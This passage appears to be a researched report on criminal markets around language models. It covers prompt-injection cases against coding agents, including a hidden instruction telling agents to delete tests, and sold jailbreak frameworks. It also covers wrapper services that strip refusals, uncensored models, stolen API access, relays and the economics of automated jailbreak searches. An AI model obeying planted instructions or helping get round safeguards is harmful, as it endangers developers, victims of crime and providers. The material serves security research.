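In a demonstration with no victim, Mozilla's 0DIN built a repository whose setup instructions led a coding agent to download and run a program that gave the attacker control of the developer's machine. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) explains that the repository's files contained no malicious code for a reader to find. Plugin4Shell, a flaw that researchers disclosed in September 2026, affected four major coding agents but didn't depend on prompt injection. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that the agents failed to check that a plugin's code matched the approved version.

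Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a protest against AI agents in public code. The output of jqwik, a testing library, contains a hidden instruction for AI agents to delete their jqwik tests. It is unclear whether any agent has done so. Hackaday also reports that people took over well-known accounts on Meta's sites without planting any text, by asking the company's customer service bot to change the email address or password.

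### Whether anyone sells injections

None of these surveys, competitions and incident reports describes anyone selling an injection technique. This is only weak evidence that no trade exists, because they examined web pages, models and attacks, not criminal forums. Google's survey found the closest thing to a commercial product, which was elaborate self-promotion that a search-optimisation program had apparently written and inserted into a website.

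An injection may also be harder to sell than a jailbreak, because planting it on a public page lets others copy it. Detailed knowledge of one company's agent could be valuable only to someone attacking that company, and only until the company changes its set-up. A general template would be a better product. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, one participant wrote 63 versions of a single template. Together, they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

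## Jailbreaks and unrestricted chatbots for sale

Unlike prompt injections, jailbreaks are sold openly. Sellers advertise them on forums and Telegram, alongside chatbots they claim will answer anything. Buyers of these chatbots usually can't tell which model generates the answers.

### Jailbreak instructions and frameworks

The simplest product is a set of jailbreak instructions. *Weaponized AI* (2026), a white paper from Group-IB, a security company that monitors criminal forums, gives a typical one-time price of $30. Sellers claim that some of these step-by-step guides work on any mainstream chatbot. A "jailbreak framework" usually comes by subscription. The customer gets reusable templates for several models, and the seller replaces the ones that stop working.

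Group-IB gives BRUTUS, which a seller advertised on the Russian-language forum Exploit, as an example of a jailbreak framework. Its web page about detecting jailbreaks puts the price of such frameworks at $50 to $200 a month. A single jailbreak prompt may stop working once defenders can recognize it. Group-IB describes a template that was on sale in October and was in public detection rules by December. The seller released a second version weeks later. Since many jailbreaks are available free on forums, subscribers are probably paying mostly for these updates.

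Group-IB describes BRUTUS as a collection of templates in one place and lists it among unrestricted chatbots in another, so it is unclear what kind of product it is. Group-IB also explains how the seller packages BRUTUS, but not how often the templates work.

Group-IB's figures for the size of this trade also conflict. According to the web page, analysts had found 251 requests and offers for jailbreaks on dark web forums by the end of September 2025, almost twice as many as in all of 2024. But according to the white paper, which the page cites as its source, posts in the first nine months of 2025 "almost equaled" the total for 2024. The quarterly figures in the white paper's chart add up to only 214 posts on the dark web and Telegram together from January 2024 to September 2025, so 251 can't be the number for nine months of 2025. That number appears in another chart, apparently as the count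 of posts about ChatGPT and other OpenAI models since January 2021, and Group-IB warns that this chart may contain duplicates.

The white paper's figures are the better ones to use, and they describe a small trade of about ten posts a month. By comparison, Shen and colleagues found 1,405 free jailbreaks from a single year. However, some sales leave no public post to count. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) quotes a forum member who said in June 2026 that cheap jailbreak prompts were selling through Telegram channels and bots.

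### A seller who began with a free tutorial

In *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*, Maor (2026), who works for the security vendor Cato Networks, followed one person from sharing techniques to building a product. On 13 March 2026, a Russian-speaking newcomer calling himself Trim posted a free guide to jailbreaking Claude Opus on a cybercrime forum. He described six techniques, recommended other models for requests that Claude still refused, and told readers where to buy cheap resold keys. He claimed his income depended on these methods, but he wasn't selling anything yet and said he wanted to earn the forum's trust. Another member replied that the methods worked.

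On 21 June, Trim returned with AI Pentest Checker, a program that scans a website for security flaws and produces a report in under ten minutes. It uses Claude Opus 4.8 to follow up the most serious flaws and GLM-5, an open-weight model, to write reports on how to exploit them. Fourteen conventional scanning tools do much of the remaining work.

Maor describes the result as "commercially deployed", which goes further than his evidence. Trim was offering free keys to the first 50 testers and looking for partners to help him make money from the program. Maor reports no paying customers, and he relies on Trim's own description of what the program can do. The case still shows that a seller can build a product around a jailbroken model within about three months of publishing a tutorial.

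Trim also said that he adapted the program's system prompt from a leaked prompt for Claude Fable 5. Maor considers this a serious escalation because an attacker who knows the exact wording of a model's rules can look for a way around each one. Knowing the wording could help an attacker get past refusals, but it would not reveal how Fable 5's classifiers work.

### Kriminal and the models it rents

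Kriminal is a wrapper service that offers answers with "no filters, no guardrails". It runs on the ordinary web, where Google indexes it, and takes payment in cryptocurrency. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* presents good evidence that Kriminal is a jailbreak running on another company's API, although its operators advertised it on a criminal network as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API".

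ThreatDown, a security vendor, examined the code that Kriminal's website sends to every visitor's browser. The code lists the companies that supply the service, each with a link to the page where Kriminal's operators top up their credit. It describes xAI's Grok as the main model for all chats. Some requests go to Mistral Large or Llama 3.3 through OpenRouter, a legitimate company that passes requests to many models. Another company, Tavily, supplies web search.

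The researchers then asked the chatbot what it was. It said it was Grok, named Tavily as its search provider, and gave them the instructions that Kriminal adds to every request to stop the model refusing. ThreatDown treats these answers as only suggestive, since operators can make a chatbot give any answer. The chatbot also claimed to be Grok 4, while the code lists versions of Grok 3. But both methods pointed to xAI, and the researchers consider this their most defensible finding, according to SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*.

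The evidence for Claude is much weaker. Kriminal charges 15 cents a message for a model called CIPHER, which it labels as Claude, and 10 cents for its Grok model. The code doesn't show how Kriminal gets access to Claude. ThreatDown still concludes that Kriminal uses Claude to analyze long documents, but customers who pay for CIPHER could be getting a different model.

Kriminal's four paid plans run from $12.99 a month for about 200 messages to $99 for about 1,800, or 5 to 6.5 cents a message. The most expensive plan adds four "agents" for tracing money, writing exploits, analysing documents and inventing identities. According to its website, Kriminal has more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. If those figures are genuine, the average user has sent eight messages, slightly more than a day's worth on the cheapest plan, so most users were probably just trying it out.

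Other services also depend on legitimate companies. ThreatDown also examined the websites of WormGPT, DadGPT and Xanthorox, and SecureWorld's *Age of AI Cybercrime Report Gives Orgs Six-Month Window to Act* reports that xAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenRouter were among the recurring suppliers. *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, by Ciancaglini and Sancho of the security company Trend Micro, likewise found that criminals in 2025 continued to rely on jailbreaking commercial models.

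A wrapper can also be less useful than the product it imitates. Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* describes a hands-on test in which Xanthorox couldn't access the internet or the dark web, so it couldn't provide up-to-date information about a company or person a criminal might want to target.

### What the services of 2023 could do

Criminals were already reselling mainstream models in 2023, when Lin and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of the trade. They collected 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums, and used 145 keywords, GPT-4 and manual review to find the relevant ones. Only 25 listings, on five of the sites, advertised malicious LLM services. These listings covered 14 services. The researchers bought seven and got two more as free samples, and at least four of these nine services ran on OpenAI's models.

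The researchers then tested the output of 207 samples, most of them free public projects rather than paid services. Quality depended on the product and the task. DarkGPT and EscapeGPT were good at writing malicious code that compiled and evaded VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. WolfGPT wrote readable phishing emails that got past a spam filter. The services were generally worse at making phishing websites, although EscapeGPT produced working ones that escaped detection. These tests are somewhat lenient, because code can compile and pass a virus scan without doing what the buyer wanted.

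Sales are a poor guide to quality. WormGPT took in more than $28,000 in two months, equivalent to roughly 235 monthly payments at its listed price of €109. Yet Lin and colleagues paid for access and never received it, and other buyers made the same complaint.

### Luciferus and the supply of uncensored models

A seller can avoid depending on companies like xAI by running an open-weight model himself. Luciferus, which appeared on the Exploit forum on 24 August 2026, seems to work this way. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports an investigation of it by the security company Sophos. The seller presents Luciferus as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude and claims to have his own model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos could not verify the claim about the model. Its researchers think Luciferus is built on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese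 company Alibaba, but have low confidence in this.

Sophos asked the cheapest version of Luciferus to write a simple program for controlling someone else's computer remotely. The chatbot explained in Russian how such a program works and supplied the code. This supports the claim that it answers requests for malware, although one request is a very small sample. The researchers did not run the code, so the test provides little evidence of its quality.

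The price is also uncertain, because the forum advert lists three plans at $35, $55 and $75 a month, while the Luciferus website lists three with different names at $22, $34.75 and $47.14. Only the advert mentions a private model trained on the buyer's own data, at a price to be agreed.

If Luciferus does run on Qwen, it is more stable than Kriminal, because Alibaba can't withdraw or change a copy the seller has already downloaded. But a customer on the ordinary plans still has to trust the seller with his requests and his money.

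He could avoid that risk by running one of the many uncensored models himself. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for such models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Testing hundreds of thousands of models was impractical, so they mapped how 17,104 of them were related to one another and to the datasets used in training. They used these links to infer which models were uncensored. For example, a model trained on data from which all the refusals had been removed was probably uncensored. Starting from 1,218 known uncensored models, they identified 11,598 in total.

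In tests, all 84 models in a random sample were uncensored. By the rule of three, fewer than about 4% of the models on the list are likely to be mistakes. But the study's broad definition of "uncensored" includes models that never had safeguards to remove, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which had been downloaded more than 19 million times. Most of those downloads probably had nothing to do with crime.

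Lin, Li and colleagues then checked public directories of AI tools and identified 188 web applications that used 543 models. Of these models, 173 were uncensored, and they appeared in 52 of the applications. Uses ranged from erotic role play and storytelling to malware and help with hacking, so the study covers a market much wider than cybercrime. The clearest commercial success was Muah.AI, a companion chatbot that reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month.

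On three underground forums, the researchers found 32 listings related to uncensored models. Experienced members taught newcomers to build cheap substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT, and shared scripts to help them. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) also found forum members of all skill levels exploring models they could run themselves. They wanted to avoid moderation and account bans, and to keep their activities private.

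The supply of uncensored models has stayed large. ThreatDown's *Guardrail-Free AI Has Gone Mainstream, Fueling a New Era of Cybercrime* counts 6,644 models on Hugging Face that their makers advertise as free of guardrails, with more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. ThreatDown counted only models advertised this way, while Lin, Li and colleagues also inferred the status of models whose descriptions didn't mention it, so ThreatDown's lower number doesn't show that uncensored models have become rarer.

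Oleg Skulkin of the Russian security company BI.ZONE told the Russian newspaper Vedomosti that most customers of the paid services are beginners, who don't want to bypass a model's safeguards or run one on their own hardware. In the same article, *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов*, Nikita Pryamukhin of the security company Solar says that a ready-made service can be cheaper than running a powerful model oneself, but that removing a model's restrictions doesn't make it more intelligent.

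### The many products called WormGPT

Customers looking for a particular service may not know which product they are buying. The first WormGPT appeared on Hack Forums in June 2023 and ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. According to Enterprise Security Tech, WormGPT closed that August after the journalist Brian Krebs identified its developer. Other sellers then began using the name.

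Cato Networks examined two of the later versions. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* reports that one ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI, and the other was a wrapper around Grok. A seller posted the Mixtral version on BreachForums in October 2024, and the Grok version appeared in February 2025. In both cases, the sellers had written a system prompt to change how an existing model behaved.

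Unit 42 tested another version, WormGPT 4, in late 2025. The Russian magazine Хакер (2025) reports that WormGPT 4's Telegram channel had 571 subscribers and that the developers did not disclose the underlying model. It might be a specially trained model or just a jailbroken one, though Unit 42 calls it a "purpose-built" malicious model. When the researchers asked for ransomware, WormGPT 4 wrote a script that encrypted PDF files and included a ransom note with a 72-hour deadline. The script still needed manual work to get past ordinary security software.

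Unit 42 also tested KawaiiGPT, which is free on GitHub. Its developers reported more than 500 registered users. KawaiiGPT wrote a convincing phishing email and a script for moving from one computer to others on a network. TechRadar's *Malicious LLMs are letting even unskilled hackers to craft dangerous new malware* reports that Unit 42 considered KawaiiGPT worse than WormGPT 4 but still fairly capable.

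The most detailed look inside a WormGPT came from a leak of its source code. In a study reported in December 2026, the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University in St Petersburg found that the service used Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. According to CNews' *Positive Technologies и ИТМО* (2026), a system prompt instructed the model to act as an AI without restrictions, and the service based its answers on public cybersecurity articles. The adverts also promised automatic scanning of computers for open ports and viruses that rewrite their own code, but neither feature existed.

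More than 4,000 people had registered with this service, but only about 200 (5%) had paid. Because the researchers had access to leaked material, these figures are more reliable than the user numbers sellers publish, though they cover only one service. They suggest that registrations are a poor measure of the trade.

These are the five versions for which researchers or reporters have described the underlying model, or tried to:

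| Product | Appeared or reported | Underlying model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original WormGPT | June 2023 | GPT-J | Enterprise Security Tech |
| Version on BreachForums | October 2024 | Mixtral | The Record |
| Another version on BreachForums | February 2025 | Grok | The Record |
| WormGPT 4 | November 2025 | Not disclosed | Хакер |
| Version with leaked source code | December 2026 | Mistral-7B | Ведомости |

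A review of one WormGPT is therefore little help in judging another. The name still attracts attention. The Russian security company Red Security analysed more than 700,000 adverts on underground forums from October 2025 to October 2026, and CNews' *Red Security* (2026) reports that WormGPT appeared in more posts than any other criminal LLM service.

Misleading descriptions are common, but nobody has measured what share of the whole market they make up. Researchers are more likely to publish an analysis when it exposes a false claim, and leaks and careless websites make some services easier to investigate than well-run ones. Rapid7 finds that some services are useful to criminals, while others are public models repackaged and sold at inflated prices. Group-IB confirmed that one service, Nytheon AI, worked as an unrestricted chatbot, but only its sellers say that it combines several open-weight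 models into one with 80 billion parameters. For other services, researchers have only the advert. *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (Ticong, 2026) describes a service that the security company Trellix found on BreachForums in August 2026 but could not independently verify.

### How much the services cost

Sellers seem to be moving from individual prompts to complete services. Red Security found that adverts for packaged AI services tripled in a year and reached 34% of posts about attacks and fraud using AI. That is a share of the AI posts, not of the 700,000 adverts, and CNews doesn't give the number of AI posts. Prompts, instructions and deepfakes still outnumbered the packages. About 40% of the packages were unrestricted chatbots, and another 40% were specialised tools for tasks such as phishing or finding flaws in websites.

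Group-IB estimates that at least three sellers offer unrestricted chatbots on their own servers, probably with more than 1,000 customers in total. The prices below are asking prices, and nobody has shown how many customers paid them in full.

| Product | Asking price | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT (original) | From €60 a month to €5,000 for a private installation | June 2023 | Enterprise Security Tech |
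| WormGPT | €109 a month | July 2023 | Lin and colleagues |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | August 2023 | Lin and colleagues |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | 2023 | Lin and colleagues |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | 2023 | Lin and colleagues |
| Jailbreak instructions | $30 once | 2025 | Group-IB |
| Jailbreak frameworks | $50–200 a month | 2025 | Group-IB |
| Unrestricted chatbots on sellers' own servers | $30–200 a month | 2025 | Group-IB |
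| WormGPT 4 | $50 a month, or $220 for lifetime access | November 2025 | Хакер |
| KawaiiGPT | Free | November 2025 | Хакер |
| Kriminal | Free, or $12.99–99 a month | 2026 | ThreatDown |
| Luciferus, forum advert | $35–75 a month | August 2026 | Markovic |
| Luciferus, website | $22–47.14 a month | September 2026 | Markovic |
| General-purpose models sold as "hacker AI" | $60–700 | December 2026 | CNews |
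| Standard subscriptions, BI.ZONE's estimate | $20–50 a month | December 2026 | Ведомости |
| Premium subscriptions, BI.ZONE's estimate | $200–350 a month, with a few up to $1,000 | December 2026 | Ведомости |

The named monthly services of 2025 and 2026 mostly cost less than those of 2023, but they are different products from different sellers, so this is weak evidence that prices have fallen. FreedomGPT charged ten cents per message in 2023, and Kriminal charges the same for its Grok model, which is far more capable than the Llama 2 model behind FreedomGPT.

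Lin and colleagues also compared the prices of the 2023 services ($5 to $199) with that of conventional malware ($399) and concluded that the chatbots were a cheaper source of malicious code. But buyers of conventional malware expect a finished program, while a chatbot's customer may get a script like the one from WormGPT 4, which still needed work by someone who knew how to evade security software.

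## Stolen and resold access to models

Any service that runs on a hosted model needs accounts with the model's provider. Kriminal's operators apparently buy credit from xAI and other companies, but some sellers use accounts that someone else pays for or that a provider gives away. Many of these sellers sell only the access and leave the customer to deal with the model's refusals.

### Where the access comes from

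Programmers sometimes publish an API key by accident along with their code. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) covers an investigation by Google's threat analysts and Mandiant, Google's incident response business. One group they followed collected keys from public GitHub repositories and tested them with requests too small to set off the victims' alarms. According to ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*, malware that steals data saved in browsers now also searches developers' computers for the settings files of AI tools, which often hold API keys in plain text. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes a group that collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals.

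A hijacked cloud account can be worth more than a single key. Companies rent computers from cloud providers such as Amazon and Google, which also sell access to LLMs. In the attack that Sysdig's *LLMjacking* described in May 2024, intruders broke into a system running vulnerable web software, took the owner's cloud credentials and targeted ten hosted LLM services. Attackers have since learned to switch on AI services that the victim wasn't using, as they did in several of Mandiant's 2026 cases, so a company that has never used an LLM can still get a large bill for one. ITmedia describes an intruder who entered a company's Google Cloud account with a leaked GitHub token, applied for more graphics processors and used them to run his own AI system at the company's expense.

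The bills can grow quickly. Business Standard (2026) reports a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which an attacker with a hijacked cloud identity made nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* quotes Google as saying that some victims' charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day and that a few reached $1 million in total. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* claims that costs can reach six digits in six minutes. That looks exaggerated, because even in the worst case that Help Net Security describes, a victim lost nearly $1 million in just under eight hours, or about $100,000 every 50 minutes.

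Sellers can also get access without breaking into anything, by opening many accounts to collect the free trials and promotional credits that providers use to attract customers. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) reports on a service whose adverts attribute its low prices to bonus credits, such as the $100 that Amazon's cloud business gives to new users of its AI platform. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of Kilo Code, a maker of coding tools, where attackers opened thousands of accounts to claim free credits, then resold the accounts or sent other people's requests through them. The paper also cites the payments company Stripe, which suspected that 7.4% of customer sign-ups at AI companies involved people abusing multiple accounts. That figure presumably includes individuals who wanted a second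 free trial.

### Exposed servers and Operation Bizarre Bazaar

Some companies run models on their own servers and forget to require a password. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) set up a honeypot, a decoy that imitated a badly secured server, to see who looks for such servers. They recorded 35,000 attack sessions over 40 days in December 2025 and January 2026. (They also report an average of 972 a day, which fits 36 days better than 40.) The attackers found servers through public search engines for internet-connected devices and began trying to exploit them within hours of their appearing in the results.

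Cohen and Fogel of Pillar Security traced part of this activity to a reseller who calls himself Hecker, whose business they named Operation Bizarre Bazaar. The business finds exposed servers by watching public scan results or running its own scanners. Computers linked to it then test each server for which models it offers and how well they answer. These tests came two to eight hours after the public scans, on average. Hecker then sells access through an online shop, where he claims to offer models from more than 30 providers. He advertises on Discord and Telegram and accepts cryptocurrency and PayPal. Techzine's *first large scale llmjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports a discount of 40–60%.

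There is good evidence that this shop exists and that its operators test exposed servers. Cohen and Fogel claim "complete attribution", but they have only an alias, which appears in the greeting on the shop's administration page. The site also shares infrastructure with another service that has been publicly accused of attacking its competitors. The 35,000 sessions came from three separate actors. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a different campaign, which was looking for servers that connect models to a company's files and databases.

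The honeypot also doesn't show where the shop gets most of the access it sells. An exposed server running an open-weight model can't supply Claude or GPT unless it also holds a key to one of them, so a shop with 30 providers probably has other sources. Morin's *LLMjacking* (2026), written for Sysdig, presents the operation as confirmation that LLMjacking has become a commercial trade, as researchers predicted in 2024. Her details match Cohen and Fogel's, so the two accounts should count as one piece of evidence.

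### How relays pool accounts

Google's analysts found that the people who break into companies are often not the people who sell the access, which is a stronger sign of an organised trade. The sellers run relays, which Google calls "LLM mixers". Clubic's *Abonnements IA à prix cassés pour les clients* explains that the seller keeps the customer's subscription fee, while the company whose key was stolen pays for the requests. The customer never needs to see the key, so he can't copy or resell it.

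One relay, Jet Night, advertises unlimited access to the most advanced models for about $60 a month, when a comparable legitimate subscription costs between $100 and $250. Google believes that Jet Night can make a profit at that price only by using stolen keys. At least one supplier has provided it with stolen keys. That supplier made more than 500,000 calls in less than eight hours, causing the loss of nearly $1 million described above. Jet Night would need about 16,000 customers to pay for a month to bring in that much, so the victims' losses probably far exceed what the sellers earn.

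Pooling accounts reduces the disruption from losing any one of them. When a provider bans one account, a relay with 200 similar accounts loses 0.5% of its capacity and sends the next request through another, while someone with a single account has to stop. If a replacement account costs *r* and an account handles *L* requests before the provider or the victim shuts it down, lost accounts add *r*/*L* to the cost of each request. For example, a hypothetical $5 account that lasts for 1,000 requests adds half a cent per request.

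Real accounts vary, however, and a large company's key may carry much of a relay's traffic. Jet Night has announced several outages on Telegram, which probably happened because victims found the break-ins and revoked their keys. Relays also try to get more use out of each victim's account. TechRadar quotes Google on an attacker who kept creating and deleting accounts inside a victim's cloud service to get around rate limits.

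LB.ua's *FT* (2026), an account of a Financial Times article of 26 September, reports that some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider bans the customer's login. The article quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, whose researchers found access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, which would cut a $200 monthly subscription to $6. Jet Night's discount is smaller, with a price 40–76% below the legitimate ones. An extreme discount may partly reflect the risk that the account will soon stop working.

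According to IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售 AI 模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%*, Hultquist also says victims are slow to notice because companies are still working out how much AI they need, so a sudden jump in use can look like normal adoption.

### Relays that deliver a different model

A relay can also save money by answering with a cheaper model than the one it advertises. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in "shadow APIs", the paper's term for services that resell access to well-known models, bypass the providers' regional restrictions and don't disclose how they reach the models.

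To find them, the researchers began with 2,113 papers with published code from two AI conferences in 2024. Of the 92 projects that used an LLM's API, 21 went through a shadow API. They then searched GitHub for other code that used the same addresses, and identified 17 services and 187 papers that relied on them. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote up their results.

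The researchers chose three popular services, which they call A, E and H, and tested eight models on each between September and December 2025. They mainly used fingerprinting, which means sending a model a fixed set of questions and comparing its answers with those of known models. The table shows the closest match wherever it differed from the advertised model.

| Advertised model | Service A | Service E | Service H |
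|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | As advertised | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | As advertised |
| GPT-5-mini | As advertised | As advertised | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | As advertised |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | As advertised | As advertised | As advertised |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | As advertised | As advertised | As advertised |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | As advertised | Gemma 2 9B |
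| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | As advertised | DeepSeek-Chat |

Eleven of the 24 combinations failed the test. In another three, the closest match was the advertised model, but the answers were unusually far from the official ones. When Zhang and colleagues tried the test on services they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of the honest cases and missed 5% of the substitutions, so chance errors can't explain most of the failures.

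In four of the eleven failures, the closest match was larger or newer than the model advertised, so a failure doesn't always mean that the customer got a worse model. Service A's customers still overpaid for Gemini 2.0 Flash, at about seven times the official price. The apparent replacement of GPT-5 by GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, is doubtful. On AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics test, the two services in question scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5, while Qwen2.5-7B, which is similar in size to GLM-4-9B, scored 3.3%. The fingerprinting may have misidentified some other model as GLM-4-9B.

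Passing the test did not guarantee quality either. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed on all three services, but through them it answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.8% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services turned off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money, but couldn't confirm it. Price had no detectable relation to the loss of accuracy, though 24 cases are too few to rule out a modest one.

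These differences also matter to someone who tests jailbreaks through a relay. One published attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash produced answers with an average harmfulness score of 0.90 through the official API, but about 0.67 through the three services. An attacker who relied on a relay could therefore discard a jailbreak that works on the real model. A relay could also make a jailbreak look more effective than it is. On another attack, service A's answers for GPT-5-mini scored higher than the official ones, though both scores were close to zero.

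Zhang and colleagues showed that relays can mislead customers. They did not establish how any of the three services got its access, so their results are not evidence that these services used stolen accounts.

### Free access turned into an API

Some relays run on access that providers give away. Hou and colleagues studied what they call freeloading, in which software turns the free access offered through a provider's website or app into an API for other programs, against the provider's rules. One such project let coding tools use the customer service chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle as their model.

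The researchers first examined 100 GitHub repositories by hand and found 76 that fitted their definition. They used these to work out what to look for, then ran 24 searches that returned 5,181 repositories. After removing lists and tutorials, they narrowed the rest in stages:

| Stage | Repositories left |
|---|---|
| Contains a working program | 5,032 |
| Offers an API that other programs can call | 1,216 |
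| Passes the request to a model and returns its answer | 767 |
| Uses free access to a provider's website or app | 510 |

An LLM traced the requests through the code, and the researchers checked all 510 results and rejected three. They then added the original 76 and removed duplicates, which gave them 513 projects. They also checked 100 of the excluded repositories and found that two belonged in the collection. If that sample is representative, the screening missed roughly 90 projects, in addition to any that aren't on GitHub or that the searches didn't find.

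The 513 projects contained 1,588 paths to 64 services. A path is one route through the code from a customer's request to the service and back. DeepSeek's website was the most common source, used by 105 projects, followed by the websites of Gemini (86), Qwen (57) and ChatGPT (37). On 83.2% of the paths, the software imitates the requests that the provider's website or app would send. On the rest, it controls a browser or the provider's app.

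On 304 paths (19.1%), the software can choose among several accounts or rotate them. In one project that the researchers examined closely, the project issues its own keys to customers, who never see the real accounts. The software sends each request through the first account that still has free use left for the chosen model, so ten free accounts can provide up to ten times one account's allowance. Another project uses the access that ChatGPT gives to people who haven't signed in, so OpenAI has no registered account to ban.

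The 19.1% figure measures what the code can do, so it doesn't show how many people rotate accounts or sell the resulting access. A hobbyist with one account and a reseller with thousands can use the same program. There is some evidence of reselling, though. In April 2026, the maintainer of a project based on DeepSeek complained that people were registering accounts in bulk and using his software to relay requests for others.

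Hou and colleagues found that 93% of the projects dated from 2026, and almost half from August to October alone. The number of projects probably did grow rapidly, as they conclude, but these figures overstate the growth because the search missed older projects that had gone offline before November 2026. Many of the new projects also contain old code. In 283 of them, the record of changes began before the project was created, and 90 shared parts of that record with another project. Of 199 projects that the researchers could follow for three months after the month of creation, 110 had no further changes. The typical project had one GitHub bookmark, while the ten most popular had 89% of all bookmarks. There are far fewer distinct products than copies, as there were with the DAN prompts of 2023.

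Hou and colleagues could read the terms of 62 of the 64 services, and 58 of those explicitly banned at least one of the practices involved, such as automated access, sharing accounts or passing the service on to others. The researchers reported all 513 projects to GitHub and notified the 64 services.

### Who the customers are

Many relay customers make only ordinary requests that a model wouldn't refuse. OpenAI doesn't offer its API in China, Russia or Iran, and high prices and the need for foreign payment methods keep out others. Most of the researchers whose papers relied on shadow APIs worked in places with such restrictions, including China. Zhang and colleagues don't treat using a shadow API as misconduct in itself, but they want researchers to disclose it. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) found a similar range of motives among the thieves, from free personal use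 to selling access to people in sanctioned countries or people a provider had banned.

A customer often can't tell whether the access he buys is stolen. A low price is a warning sign, but a relay that runs on promotional credits can be just as cheap. Either way, he has to trust the operator with his requests. Poison Claude's operator can see every prompt that customers send, according to The Hacker News. Those prompts could include an employer's code or evidence of the customer's own crimes.

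Criminals also buy resold access. LB.ua reports that hackers want expensive models for extortion, espionage and cyberwarfare. Hultquist says that cheap access gives attackers an economic advantage over defenders, who need the same tools. The forum member Trim, who published the free guide to jailbreaking Claude, told readers where to buy cheap resold keys. People also use relays to copy a model by collecting its answers in bulk, and to write phishing messages and malicious commands, according to PromptRiskDB, which reproduces an entry from the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI.

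None of these investigations measures what share of customers use the access for crime. ITmedia reports that the number of buyers and sellers of AI accounts rose sharply in 2026 on the dark web forums that Google monitors, and the average price more than doubled. Demand was concentrated on models such as Claude and Gemini and on coding tools such as Cursor and Devin. Hackers may want coding tools to write malware, but many programmers would also want them at a discount for ordinary work.

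This mixture makes relays harder to police. A relay combines requests from many customers and spreads them over many accounts, sometimes on several cloud platforms, so the few requests that would reveal an attacker are hard to pick out. A provider that bans a hijacked account also cuts off the innocent company that owns it.

### Cheap accounts and automated attacks

Resold access makes an automated search for jailbreaks less expensive by lowering both the price of each attempt, *c* in the cost formula, and the cost of bans. In the earlier example, an attacker needed 1,275 attempts at five cents each, or about $64. Suppose the provider bans an account after 50 harmful requests, and each account costs $5. The search then uses up 26 accounts, which cost $130, about twice as much as the attempts. If a seller replaces banned logins for free, the attacker doesn't pay that $130, and a discount on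 the access also reduces the $64.

The seller would bear the cost instead, and might soon drop a customer who kept getting accounts banned. An attacker who uses a relay also risks searching for jailbreaks on the wrong model. None of the investigations describes anyone running an attack pipeline through a relay, so the saving is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

Extra accounts can also raise the success rate by allowing more attempts. A ban after ten attempts would have limited Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues' pipeline to succeeding on 40% of the requests on gpt-oss-120B. With ten accounts for each request, an attacker could make all 100 attempts and reach 90%, unless the provider linked the accounts to the same person or required identity checks that made new accounts hard to get.

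## What sets the price of an LLM exploit

The easier a jailbreak is to find, the less anyone needs to pay for one. Cheap accounts make the search easier, and better safeguards make it harder. Software exploits have had an organised market for much longer, and that market shows how the trade works when exploits are hard to find.

### The market for software zero-days

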